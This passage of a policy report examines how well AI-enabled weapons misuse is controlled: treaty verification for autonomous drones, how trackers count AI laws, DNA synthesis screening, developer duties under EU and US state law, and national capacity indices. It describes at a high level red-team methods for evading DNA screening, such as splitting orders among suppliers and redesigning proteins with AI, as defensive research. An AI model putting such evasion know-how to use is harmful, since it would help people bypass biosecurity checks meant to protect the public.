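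Limits on missiles are easier to verify than limits on autonomous weapons because missiles are large and take a long time to build. Under the first START treaty, inspectors could stay permanently at certain plants and examine every vehicle or container big enough to hold a missile. Autonomy in a weapon is mostly software. The same drone can wait for an operator's approval or attack without it, and an update can switch it from one to the other, so an inspector who had read the code could not be sure it would stay the same even for a day. Governments would also be reluctant to show the code, because an enemy could use it to learn how to fool the weapon.

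Wreckage is a partial substitute, and Ukrainian experts used it to conclude that the Zaporizhzhia drones were autonomous. But it is available only after an attack, and a dummy antenna and encrypted memory would have made the experts' work much harder.

Verification looks more practical for the largest AI models, which could help with biological or cyber attacks, because training them takes a great deal of visible hardware. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines a possible treaty that would cap the computing power used to train a model. It reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, which would give other governments some time to notice. But such a cap would not stop people from misusing existing models or restrict software small enough to run on a drone, and better data and algorithms would keep improving new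 models below the limit.

### Members, exits and military value

Hoffman's team found that treaties from smaller negotiating forums had larger effects, and co-author Mathieu Poirier told Nautilus that those with fewer than about five countries did better than those with hundreds. The pattern is only suggestive, but it may arise partly because the need for consensus weakens texts. Downs and colleagues suggest admitting only states that will rarely need to cheat, so that members can set and enforce more demanding rules. A long list of parties may therefore be a sign that a treaty demands little of them.

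An agreement on the most advanced AI models might need only two members at first, the United States and China. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of those from China, the next closest country. Autonomous weapons have no such small group of producers. They can be built from cheap civilian parts, so a treaty that included every major arms exporter could still leave out workshops that build them.

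How easily members can leave also matters. The landmine convention requires six months' notice of withdrawal and the CCW a year. Finke reviewed agreements including START, the NPT and the BWC, and found that their exit terms mainly cover withdrawal by a single state. He expects the main consequence of breaking an AI treaty to be damage to the country's reputation, unless governments gain a technical means of shutting down each other's computers.

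A treaty's notice period protects the remaining members only if the departing state needs longer than that to rearm. A state that leaves a naval treaty still has to build its battleships, but one that has developed autonomous targeting software and kept it switched off could deploy it on the day its withdrawal took effect. A ban on use alone would therefore give very little warning, while a ban that also covered development and testing would give more. The omission of design and development from the CCW experts' September report matters for this reason too.

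The military value of a weapon probably matters most, because it determines how much a country gains by cheating. Nixon could give up biological weapons because the United States had nuclear ones and his advisers doubted that biological weapons would be of much use in war. Autonomous drones are a harder case because jamming the radio link between a drone and its operator, a standard defence, does not work on a drone that needs no link. Any army under heavy jamming therefore has a strong reason to let the software decide. A treaty that prevented this would need severe penalties, and one without them is likely either to require little of its members or to be broken.

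## Counts of national AI laws

Governments can pass domestic laws against AI-enabled weapons without waiting for a treaty. Several organisations count AI laws, but their totals are hard to use as a measure of domestic control capacity because they differ even for a single country. Recent counts of AI laws passed by the US Congress include 14, 25 and 147. These counts cover different periods, but most of the difference comes from what each organisation counts as one law.

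### How a tracker arrives at a total

AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, is a good tracker to follow step by step because it publishes its methods. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology runs it through its Emerging Technology Observatory project.

According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, staff search official sources such as Congress.gov, partly with saved queries. A person then decides whether each document "directly and substantively" addresses AI. General laws, such as the Civil Rights Act of 1964, don't count, but official guidance on applying that act to AI would.

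Next, staff split large laws with scattered passages on AI into separate documents, and give each document one of three statuses: proposed, enacted or defunct. "Enacted" includes laws that have not yet taken effect. One annotator then reads the text and decides which of 77 topic labels apply, and a second reviews the result. A language model drafts the summaries. AGORA aims to add US federal documents within a few months, but collects those of US states and other countries only as staff come across them.

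The total depends most on whether one counts laws, sections or provisions. The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 is one law, but the Emerging Technology Observatory counts 37 AI-related sections in it, and the legal researchers Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold count "nearly two dozen" AI provisions.

The same choice explains most of the disagreement about Congress. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) gives the lowest figure, 14. It is based on a search of bill titles, which misses the defence acts because their titles do not mention AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives 25 for 2016–2025, counting each law once however many AI provisions it contains. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* reports 147 documents enacted between January 2020 and March 2025, of which 111 are parts of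 defence acts and 36 come from 19 other laws. Congress passed five defence acts in that period, so the 147 documents come from about 24 laws, almost the same as Stanford's total.

### Three totals that cannot be compared

| Tracker | How it finds items | What counts as one item | Latest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's AI Index | Keyword searches, AI analysis of the texts and manual checks | One enacted national law | 96 in G20 countries, 2016–2025 |
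| OECD policy database | Largely entries from national officials | One policy initiative, such as a strategy, a funding programme or a law | Over 1,000 in more than 70 jurisdictions |
| AGORA | Searches and human screening | One law, bill or other document, or the AI-related part of a larger one | Over 1,000, mostly from the United States |

Stanford takes its data from Digital Policy Alert, a monitoring group. Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026) describes the group's method. The total of 96 is the sum of Stanford's country figures, led by the United States with 25 and South Korea with 17. The OECD total comes from *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026).

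The OECD and AGORA totals look similar but count different things. An OECD entry may be a research grant, and an AGORA entry may be one section of a failed bill. A country can also appear in the OECD database because it has published an AI strategy, even if it has passed no AI laws. Faveri and Bhasin found 95 national AI strategies, about as many as the AI laws in Stanford's count.

The three totals also don't show what the items require. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) note in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that inventories such as the OECD's often list a country's instruments and their status, but not who has to do what. Stanford's count covers only 11 of the 20 jurisdictions they studied.

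Even counts from successive editions of one tracker may not be comparable. Stanford changed its method for the 2026 report and narrowed its coverage to the G20, so a fall in a country's total since the 2025 report might not reflect any change in its laws.

### Most items are not in force

Le and colleagues built a collection of AI policies to test how well language models forecast political decisions. In an audit of 1,233 of these policies, 428 (35%) were in force, 792 (64%) were pending and 13 (1%) were dead. The total is therefore nearly three times the number that had legal effect.

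The number of defunct items is suspiciously low. A bill in the US Congress dies when the two-year Congress ends, but a tracker that isn't updated will still list it as pending. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group that uses a language model to classify AGORA's documents, found that 43% of those written as binding law were enacted, 46% were defunct and only 11% were still proposed. The two collections differ, so their shares need not match.

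Bills are an especially poor guide to law in the United States. Le and colleagues searched 82,967 bills from six Congresses, beginning in 2015, and found 558 with AI-related titles. Of these, 14 (2.5%) were enacted. A few of the others could still pass, but most expired when their Congress ended.

Laws and rules can also be delayed or repealed after enactment, and a count that records enactments but not repeals can never fall. Colorado's governor signed a broad AI law in May 2024, and a year later the state postponed its main compliance dates to mid-2026. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting exports of advanced chips and some AI models, and the Trump administration rescinded it that May. Stanford HAI still features the rule in its review of AI regulations.

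### The gap for weapons

Most AI laws concern civilian life. Stanford HAI describes four national laws in detail: an American law against intimate deepfakes and general AI frameworks in Italy, Japan and South Korea. The South Korean framework exempts AI used solely for defence or national security.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has a similar exemption. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses them. The EU treaties leave national security to member states, and the act's preamble calls international law the better framework for military AI.

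Because of the word "exclusively", a company that sells targeting software only to armies has no duties under the act for that software. If it sells the same software to guard warehouses, the act applies to the civilian use. The act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which according to the preamble include making chemical or biological weapons easier to develop. So the act could affect a chatbot that helps someone make a nerve agent, but not a drone like the one that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. A tally of laws counts the act once and doesn't record this difference.

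Counts of AI laws also omit the laws that most clearly forbid weapons misuse, because those laws predate modern AI and do not mention it. In the United States, a 1989 law makes it a crime to develop biological weapons, and a 1998 law does the same for chemical weapons. Anyone who made a nerve agent with a chatbot's help could go to prison under the 1998 law, but that law falls outside AGORA's scope. Excluding such laws makes sense for a database, since the number of general laws that might affect AI is almost unlimited. However, the count fails content validation as a measure of control over weapons misuse, because it includes laws on deepfakes and leaves out laws on nerve agents.

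### Filtering one list

Few items in AGORA's collection of US federal documents remain after filtering. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 of these documents, proposed or enacted, whose latest activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. A language model had scored each document on 24 risks, separating brief mentions from detailed measures. One risk category combines cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm.

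| Filter | Documents left |
|---|---|
| All federal documents, proposed or enacted | 684 |
| Mention cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm | 112 |
| Set out detailed measures against them | 48 |

The last two figures may be wrong because the paper's appendix puts the definition of the weapons category under the heading for fraud, and vice versa. If the headings are wrong, the correct figures are 160 and 62. Either way, fewer than one document in ten covers the subject in detail. The real share may be lower, since the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* cautions that the model tends to overstate coverage when a document uses governance language.

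Hung and colleagues did not separate bills from laws in these figures. If AGORA's overall enactment rate of 43% applied here, between 21 and 27 of the detailed documents would be law. This estimate is rough because bills on weapons may pass more or less often than other bills.

The 147 documents enacted by Congress give a better view of military AI, which is their most common subject. In a second article on the same documents, the Emerging Technology Observatory found that most of them order studies, fund research, bring people together or request further guidance. Very few place concrete requirements on AI systems. Topic labels can hide this. Some documents labelled as governing safety require a review of defences against AI-enabled biological attacks, while others seek to ensure that military systems can operate autonomously without GPS. That ability may make the equipment more dependable,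 but it also makes autonomous weapons more practical.

The last step in filtering is to read the items. The Emerging Technology Observatory has summarised eight enacted AI sections of the 2026 defence act, chosen to show the act's variety rather than as a representative sample.

| Subject of the section | Main effect |
|---|---|
| AI research institutes | Supports military AI |
| Shared environments for testing AI | Supports military AI |
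| Manufacturers of small drones | Supports military AI |
| Biological data for use with AI | Makes data easier to use, with controls on access |
| Committee on advanced AI | Plans policy, including on risks, until the end of 2027 |
| Models from DeepSeek and related Chinese firms | Bars them from Pentagon systems, with exceptions |
| American investment in foreign AI | Lets the Treasury prohibit some deals |
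| Data staff at embassies | No clear bearing on weapons |

Only the section on biological data contains a safeguard against weapons misuse inside the United States, and that section's main purpose is to make the data more useful. None of the eight limits what an autonomous weapon may do. The American requirement for human judgement in the use of force is in Pentagon rules, which a count of laws leaves out.

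### Three proposals before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, an AI policy publication, December 2026) describes three major proposals by members of Congress for regulating the most advanced AI models. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. These powers could matter a great deal for weapons misuse, because a regulator could stop the release of a model that gave too much help with biological or cyber attacks.

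| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Places government evaluators inside companies and makes developers liable for some unintended actions of their models |

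A count of enacted laws includes none of the three proposals, so the result is the same as if Congress had ignored the subject. A count of introduced bills would include at most two, because the SAFE AI Act is still a draft. Its Republican backer may improve its chances in a divided Congress more than formal introduction would. Any such count would also give equal weight to a bill that requires approval before release and one without binding safety standards.

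The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will expire. If sponsors reintroduce those bills in the next Congress, a cumulative count of bills will rise even though the proposals are not new.

### Duplicates, languages and federal states

Reintroduced bills are only one kind of duplicate. American legislators often introduce the same text in the House and the Senate, so a proposal that fails in three successive Congresses can produce six bills. They also combine proposals into a single bill. The American Leadership in AI Act, introduced in April 2026, combines more than 20 earlier ones, according to the newsletter The Framework (2026). *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI bills often reuse language from one another. Grouping bills with similar texts would give a better estimate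 of the number of separate proposals.

Language is harder to correct for. Of the 1,233 policies Le and colleagues audited, 1,162 (94%) had an English source text, including Chinese policies collected from English publications. Translation would not fix the figure for China, which has only one law in Stanford's count. Chinese regulators often govern AI through administrative rules, and Stanford HAI's timeline for 2025 lists one that requires labels on AI-generated content. A count of laws passed by parliaments therefore reflects how China makes rules more than how many it has.

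Federal systems cause the opposite problem, because states or provinces make much of the law. American states passed 150 AI laws in 2025, while Stanford counted 25 from Congress over ten years. One of the state laws, California's SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including AI help with biological and chemical weapons. It probably matters more for weapons misuse than most of the 25 federal laws, but a comparison of national parliaments leaves it out. Stanford's country totals also have no entry for the EU, so they miss the AI Act.

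### Laws that loosen rules and bills for show

A law can also reduce government control over AI. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes policies that restrict an activity from policies that enable it, but a simple count combines the two. In April 2025 Montana created a "right to compute", which lets the state restrict the lawful use of computers, including AI, only where this is "demonstrably necessary" and narrowly tailored. A count of AI laws gives this law the same weight as SB 53.

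Coding each provision separately works better than subtracting the number of loosening laws from the number of tightening ones, because a single law can do both. The Montana law, for example, also requires operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure to keep a way for humans to override the system. Schwab and colleagues coded provisions separately for their 20 jurisdictions and recorded where a provision was missing. Most of the jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied, but only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law.

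Bills are also hard to interpret, because a member of Congress who has no hope of passing one can still introduce it to please voters or embarrass an opponent. Introducing a bill is therefore little evidence that the sponsor expects it to become law (the likelihood ratio is near 1). Later steps, such as a committee vote or support from the other party, are better evidence because they use up time and political favours.

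### The case for counting

Counts are still useful as a measure of political attention. They take little work to compile, and a country's counts are fairly easy to compare from year to year if the tracker applies the same rules each time. Comparisons between countries are less reliable, because a parliament that passes many narrow laws will have a higher count than one that passes a single broad law.

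Bills also show interest long before laws do. Hung and colleagues found that several enacted measures took more than a year to pass, with the slowest taking 664 days. Hearings may give an even earlier signal. The number of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI rose from 18 in 2022 to 131 in 2023, according to Stanford HAI. State legislatures passed 49 AI laws in 2023 and 131 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). Congress and the state legislatures are separate, so it is more likely that both responded to the arrival of ChatGPT in late 2022 than that the hearings caused the state laws. The hearings probably came first because they were quicker to organise.

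For weapons, two series would be more informative than a single total. The first would track bills and hearings on weapons misuse and military AI, as a measure of attention. The second would count provisions in force, including those in older laws on biological weapons, chemical weapons and hacking, and record whether each one tightens or loosens control. It would take much more work to produce, because someone with legal training would have to read every provision and check each year that it was still in force.

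## From laws to the capacity to enforce them

Even a strict law has little effect until someone enforces it. In 1982 Japan made it a crime to develop biological weapons. In the summer of 1993 the religious group Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of its building in Tokyo, and neighbours complained about the smell. The group had used a harmless vaccine strain, so nobody fell ill. Investigators did not learn what the group had done until after its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

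Controlling weapons misuse requires a criminal offence, a duty on someone to check, an agency with staff and technical skill, a reporting channel, inspections, and penalties that the authorities actually impose. Japan had the offence in 1993, but nobody recognised the crime. Counts of laws mostly measure the offence and the duty, which a parliament can create quickly, while the other four need years of funding and staffing.

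Screening synthetic DNA orders shows how these parts fit together, and is one of the few controls that could stop someone who had already obtained a weapon design from an AI model. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents a June 2026 open letter calling for a legal duty to screen. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it, as did leaders of American companies that make the DNA.

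### How DNA screening works

A laboratory orders DNA by sending a company a sequence of letters, and the company makes the molecule and posts it. In 2002 researchers used synthetic DNA to make poliovirus. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the American screening system from that experiment to the mid-2000s, when private organisations developed screening software for companies to use voluntarily.

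The software compares each order with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. Dangerous organisms share many genes with their harmless relatives, so a good program also checks whether the match is specific to the dangerous one. If the software flags the order, an employee checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason to want the sequence. The company then ships the order, asks for more information, or refuses the order and reports it.

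A buyer can try to get round screening by ordering short pieces of DNA from several companies and joining them. To test this defence, the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers tested another way round screening, using AI to redesign dozens of harmful proteins so that their sequences changed but their function probably did not. Some screening programs missed many of the redesigned versions. After developers updated the programs, the programs caught on average 97% of the designs most likely to work.

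### The law in the US, the UK and the EU

American companies had no legal duty to screen in January 2026, according to *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025* (2026), a briefing from the advocacy group ARI. The government only required scientists with federal life-science funding to buy from suppliers that screened, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes.

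On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced the 2024 framework with a stricter policy. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the policy's main provisions in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The table compares them with the six parts of control.

| Part of control | United States, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Criminal offence | Developing biological weapons has been a federal crime since 1990 |
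| Duty to check | Suppliers to federally funded buyers must verify customers and screen every order of 50 or more DNA letters |
| Agency | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the standards and tests the software |
| Reporting channel | Screeners report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI |
| Inspections | NIST will send test orders to screeners and suppliers |
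| Penalties | Loss of federal funding, for up to five years; none possible until the rules take effect |

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. New machines must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university, so universities have a strong reason to check what their laboratories buy.

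The weakest entry is probably the agency, NIST. Its duties are "subject to the availability of funding", and the policy came without enough money for them. NIST has a great deal to do before the policy takes full effect in October 2027. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a news report in *Science*, quotes the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy, who called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get the money in time.

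The duty to check also has gaps. It does not apply to privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the rules cover new benchtop machines but not those already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back old machines but does not require it.

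Britain and the EU have gone less far:

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main text | Executive policy, November 2026 | Government guidance, October 2024 | Proposed biotechnology law, December 2025 |
| Who has to act | Federally funded buyers and their suppliers | Nobody, because the guidance is voluntary | Suppliers, if the European Parliament and member governments adopt it |
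| Penalty | Loss of funding | None | None yet |

A count of laws requiring every supplier to screen would be zero for all three, although the American rules are much more demanding than the British ones. American rules may also affect screening elsewhere. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that conditions on access to the US market could spread screening to other countries without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would want to keep their American customers.

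Congress could extend the duty to all suppliers. S. 3741, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January, would direct the Commerce Department to require screening of orders and customers (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). The bill's text describes screening as a stopgap while the government works out a broader system (U.S. Senate, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*). The House has its own bill, H.R. 10197. NTI wants Congress to merge the two and pass the result early in its next term.

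### What good screening would achieve

The biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio has published targets for measuring progress. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a target of more than 80% of suppliers screening both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% recognising dangerous sequences in realistic tests. The MIT experiment suggests that the second target is far off, though the test was hard because it used disguised fragments.

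Dangerous orders could get through even if both targets were met. Suppose exactly 80% of suppliers screen and 90% of those catch a dangerous order. A supplier picked at random would then have a 72% chance (0.8 × 0.9) of stopping the order and a 28% chance of filling it. A buyer who kept trying other suppliers would eventually succeed, but in 72% of cases at least one supplier would detect the buyer first. Screening at this level would therefore be better at detecting buyers than at stopping them. Its value would depend on whether the FBI followed up the reports, and a law on screening is not evidence that it would.

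### Older records of implementation

Governments have kept records of weapons laws for two decades. In 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state actors, and to adopt and enforce laws to do so. A committee of the Council keeps a matrix for each UN member. The matrix lists obligations, such as banning the manufacture of these weapons or controlling exports of related materials, and shows for each type of weapon whether the state has a law and has provided for enforcement.

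An entry in the enforcement column normally cites the clause that sets a penalty, so a state that has prosecuted ten smugglers can have the same entry as one that has never opened a case. The committee warns that the matrices are not a tool for measuring compliance. They also depend heavily on what governments report, and some rarely report.

Databases for the weapons conventions have a similar limit. The London non-profit VERTIC collects laws that implement the Biological Weapons Convention, and the UN Institute for Disarmament Research has worked with VERTIC on a database of national measures. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons tracks which of its 193 members have adopted the laws it regards as a minimum. Around 120 have adopted all of them.

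These records are good evidence of missing laws, and a missing law points to a real weakness. A country that has not made it a crime to produce nerve agents will struggle to prosecute someone who does. A full row in the matrix is much weaker evidence that a country can enforce its laws. Japan would have had a good entry for biological weapons in 1993, the year Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax bacteria in Tokyo.

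### Weapons duties on AI developers

The rules for the most capable AI models are much newer. The EU published a code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Signatories must test whether models with systemic risk could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or with cyber attacks. For these models, they must also decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, keep the risk below that level, and report to the European Commission's AI Office.

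California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks on catastrophic risk and to follow them. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, for example if a model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. New York's RAISE Act is similar, but it also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

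| | EU code and AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time allowed for reporting a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Fines possible from | August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

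For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, the largest European fine would be about $300 million, and the largest Californian fine for a single violation would be $1 million. The Californian fine is so small that the law probably works mainly through publicity and the fear of lawsuits.

No regulator is publicly known to have fined a developer under any of the three. In a dispute over SB 53 in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without the safeguards that OpenAI's own framework called for. OpenAI denied this and said the group had misread the framework. Developers write the frameworks they must follow, so whether a developer has broken the law can depend on how an ambiguous sentence in its framework is read.

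The reporting rules also leave out many of the cases analysts most want to know about. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of SB 53 with the EU's rules that found no duty to report near misses and no way to combine related incidents that are each too small to report. If a model gave someone useful instructions for a nerve agent and police arrested that person before anyone was hurt, the developer might not have to report it.

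Outside the United States and China, regulators mostly monitor AI rather than intervene. Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the evaluation bodies in their 20 jurisdictions can act on their findings. Only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Bans in these jurisdictions cover uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities, so authorities usually have to wait until somebody misuses a system before they can act.

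### Armies that review their own weapons

Armed forces are themselves responsible for checking that their military AI is legal. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon would break international law. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but perhaps 20 are known to review weapons regularly. They do not have to publish the results, and no outside body inspects the reviews. The rule is also harder to apply to software than to missiles, because lawyers may have to review an autonomous weapon again after every significant update.

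The United States has not joined the protocol, but the Pentagon reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Under its 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons, senior officials must also approve most weapons that select their own targets, both before development begins and before troops receive them. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this requirement in cases of urgent military need, and some defensive systems are exempt. The directive also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which does not mean that a person has to approve each target.

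President Trump's June 2026 order to update the directive may change its wording, but the number of weapons that officials have reviewed, rejected or granted waivers would be better evidence of how strictly the Pentagon applies the rules. The defence act for 2025 requires the Pentagon to report to Congress on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. If Congress published even the totals, outsiders could see whether the reviews ever block a weapon. A lack of rejections might mean that the directive had discouraged bad proposals, but a large number of waivers would more clearly suggest lax enforcement.

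### Two attempts to score capacity

In 2026 two groups tried to score how ready countries are to govern AI, beyond whether they have laws. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) sets out 25 criteria in five categories: risk and safety, feasibility, scope, individual rights, and economic effects. An assessor fixes a list of a country's official documents on a given date, then scores each sub-criterion from 1 (absent) to 5 (comprehensive), citing the passage that supports the score. If the assessor cannot tell from the search whether a provision exists, they leave the item unscored.

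Several sub-criteria directly assess capacity. On the oversight body's resources, a country scores 2 if it acknowledges the need for money and expertise without committing any, and 5 if it guarantees long-term funding and has a plan to recruit specialists. Other sub-criteria cover the body's independence, compliance monitoring and penalties.

The default weights bury these items, though. Each category counts for a fifth of the total. The feasibility category has six criteria, and the one on institutions has four sub-criteria, so the weight of resources and expertise is

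1/5 × 1/6 × 1/4 = 1/120

A country that went from no budget (a score of 1) to guaranteed funding (a score of 5) would therefore raise its overall score by 4/120, or about 0.03 points. The sub-criterion on having an implementation plan counts four times as much, because it is the only one under its criterion. For judging enforcement, the separate scores are therefore more useful than the total. Prabhakar and colleagues require assessors to report the total, but they recommend starting any comparison with the category results and the evidence behind them.

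The paper compares eight jurisdictions in prose but gives scores for only one sub-criterion, legal force, as an illustration. The EU and South Korea get a 5 for their AI statutes, and Singapore gets a 2 for its voluntary framework. The paper's scoring framework covers written policy, so even a full set of scores would not show whether anyone enforces the rules.

Assessors may also disagree. One could give the new American policy on DNA orders a 4 for legal force because it is an executive measure that creates clear duties for defined people, while another could give it a 3 because it binds only those who take federal money. Prabhakar and colleagues recommend that assessors work separately and publish their agreement as a weighted Cohen's kappa, which counts a one-point disagreement as less serious than a three-point one. Nobody has yet done this with the full framework.

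*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published by the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, goes further towards measuring practice. Researchers from two Beijing institutions and the University of Cambridge led the work, which assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators based on 130 yes-or-no questions. On each indicator, a country gets the highest of five tiers (S, A, B, C and D) whose conditions it meets. For many indicators, the top tiers require a record of action by the authorities, such as an investigation or an exercise, between January 2024 and August 2026. To reach tier A for controlling deployment, for example, a government must have suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system.

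The results weaken as the indicators move from rules towards action:

| Indicator | Countries in tier S or A |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Identifying and monitoring risks | About two-thirds |
| Responding to incidents | About 40% |
| Testing models by simulated attack | Under 40% |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
| Controlling deployment | About a fifth |

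This is the best cross-country evidence so far that enforcement lags behind policy, but the scores are flawed measures of domestic control capacity. A government that has never needed to suspend a product cannot reach tier A for deployment control. For testing, the sources include companies' own safety reports, so a country can apparently do well because it is home to a careful developer, even if its government cannot test anything. When the researchers found no public evidence, they recorded a "no", which penalises governments that keep security work secret.

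The assessment excludes military AI. It gives no total for any country and says it should not be read as a ranking. Avoiding a ranking makes sense, given what happened to an earlier, better-known index.

### How a preparedness index fared against COVID-19

In October 2019, NTI, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index. It scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their readiness for epidemics, using 140 questions and mostly public documents. One indicator covered rules on screening synthetic DNA. The United States came first overall with 83.5, the United Kingdom second with 77.9 and New Zealand 35th with 54.

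The pandemic began within months. By the end of 2020, about 350,000 Americans and 25 New Zealanders had died of COVID-19. Enoch Abbey and colleagues found that the index scores did not predict how well rich countries performed in the first months. Tess Aitken and colleagues found that higher-scoring countries reported more cases and deaths rather than fewer.

Those early comparisons were unfair. Rich countries tend to score well, but they also have older populations, who are much more likely to die of COVID-19. They also test more people and register deaths more completely. A poor country with a low score could appear to have done well because it had a young population and left most of its deaths unrecorded.

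Jorge Ledesma and colleagues tried to correct for this in 2023 by using excess mortality and adjusting for age. Excess mortality counts deaths beyond the number expected from earlier years, so it includes deaths not recorded as COVID-19. With these changes, countries with higher scores had lower excess mortality, although the United States still did much worse than expected from its score. Matt Boyd and colleagues later found a similar relationship among countries with land borders but not among islands, many of which could close their borders.

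The defence is reasonable but not conclusive. Ledesma's co-authors included people who had helped produce the index, and they chose their adjustments after the unfavourable results were known. A 2022 study in *The Lancet* by a larger group of researchers also adjusted for age and other factors across 177 countries, and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection or fatality rates. Trust in government and in other people predicted infections better. The two studies used different outcomes, which may explain part of the disagreement. On balance, the index probably contained some information about the average country but very little about how the top-ranked countries would use their capacity.

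Another problem with the American score is that the country came first for preparedness, yet the Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) describes its system as "structurally incapable of detecting and responding to certain classes of threats". Both judgements could be right if the index scored countries on how many programmes they had and the federation looked at the gaps between those programmes.

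AI capacity scores will be harder to test. COVID-19 reached almost every country within a few months and gave researchers nearly 200 outcomes to compare. Serious weapons misuse is rare, so validating a score the same way would mean waiting for attacks that the score is meant to help prevent. A country may also avoid misuse through luck.

Exercises are a more practical test. The MIT team got a clear result from its orders to 38 suppliers without waiting for an attack, and NIST is supposed to run similar tests under the new American policy. Publishing the full results would be risky, since criminals could use a list of failures to choose a supplier. Monrad and colleagues want rules that leave a bad actor unsure which suppliers might let an order through. NIST could avoid this risk and still provide an indicator by publishing the share of test orders that suppliers caught each year, without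 naming the suppliers.

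## Company announcements on blocking weapons misuse

The company that runs an AI model may see questions from someone working on a weapon months before that person places an order with a DNA supplier, which is the supplier's first chance to stop the project. The AI company can refuse to answer, close the account or call the police. Outsiders rarely see these actions, so they depend on what the company publishes, and some announcements are much easier to check than others.

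### Six kinds of announcement

| Announcement | What outsiders can check | What an insincere company would need to issue it |
|---|---|---|
| General principles | That the company published them | A web page |
| Joint pledge with other companies | Whether the company met any deadline in the pledge | Confidence that nobody will enforce it |
| Safety framework with thresholds | Whether later decisions follow the company's own rules | Vague rules, or the freedom to rewrite them |
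| Notice that a model has reached a threshold and safeguards are on | Whether the safeguards block test questions | Willingness to turn away some paying customers |
| Report on accounts banned for misuse | Very little, unless victims or police confirm a case | A few real cases and a free choice of which to publish |
| Results from outside testers | The methods and findings, if the testers publish them | A model that passes, or control over what testers see and publish |

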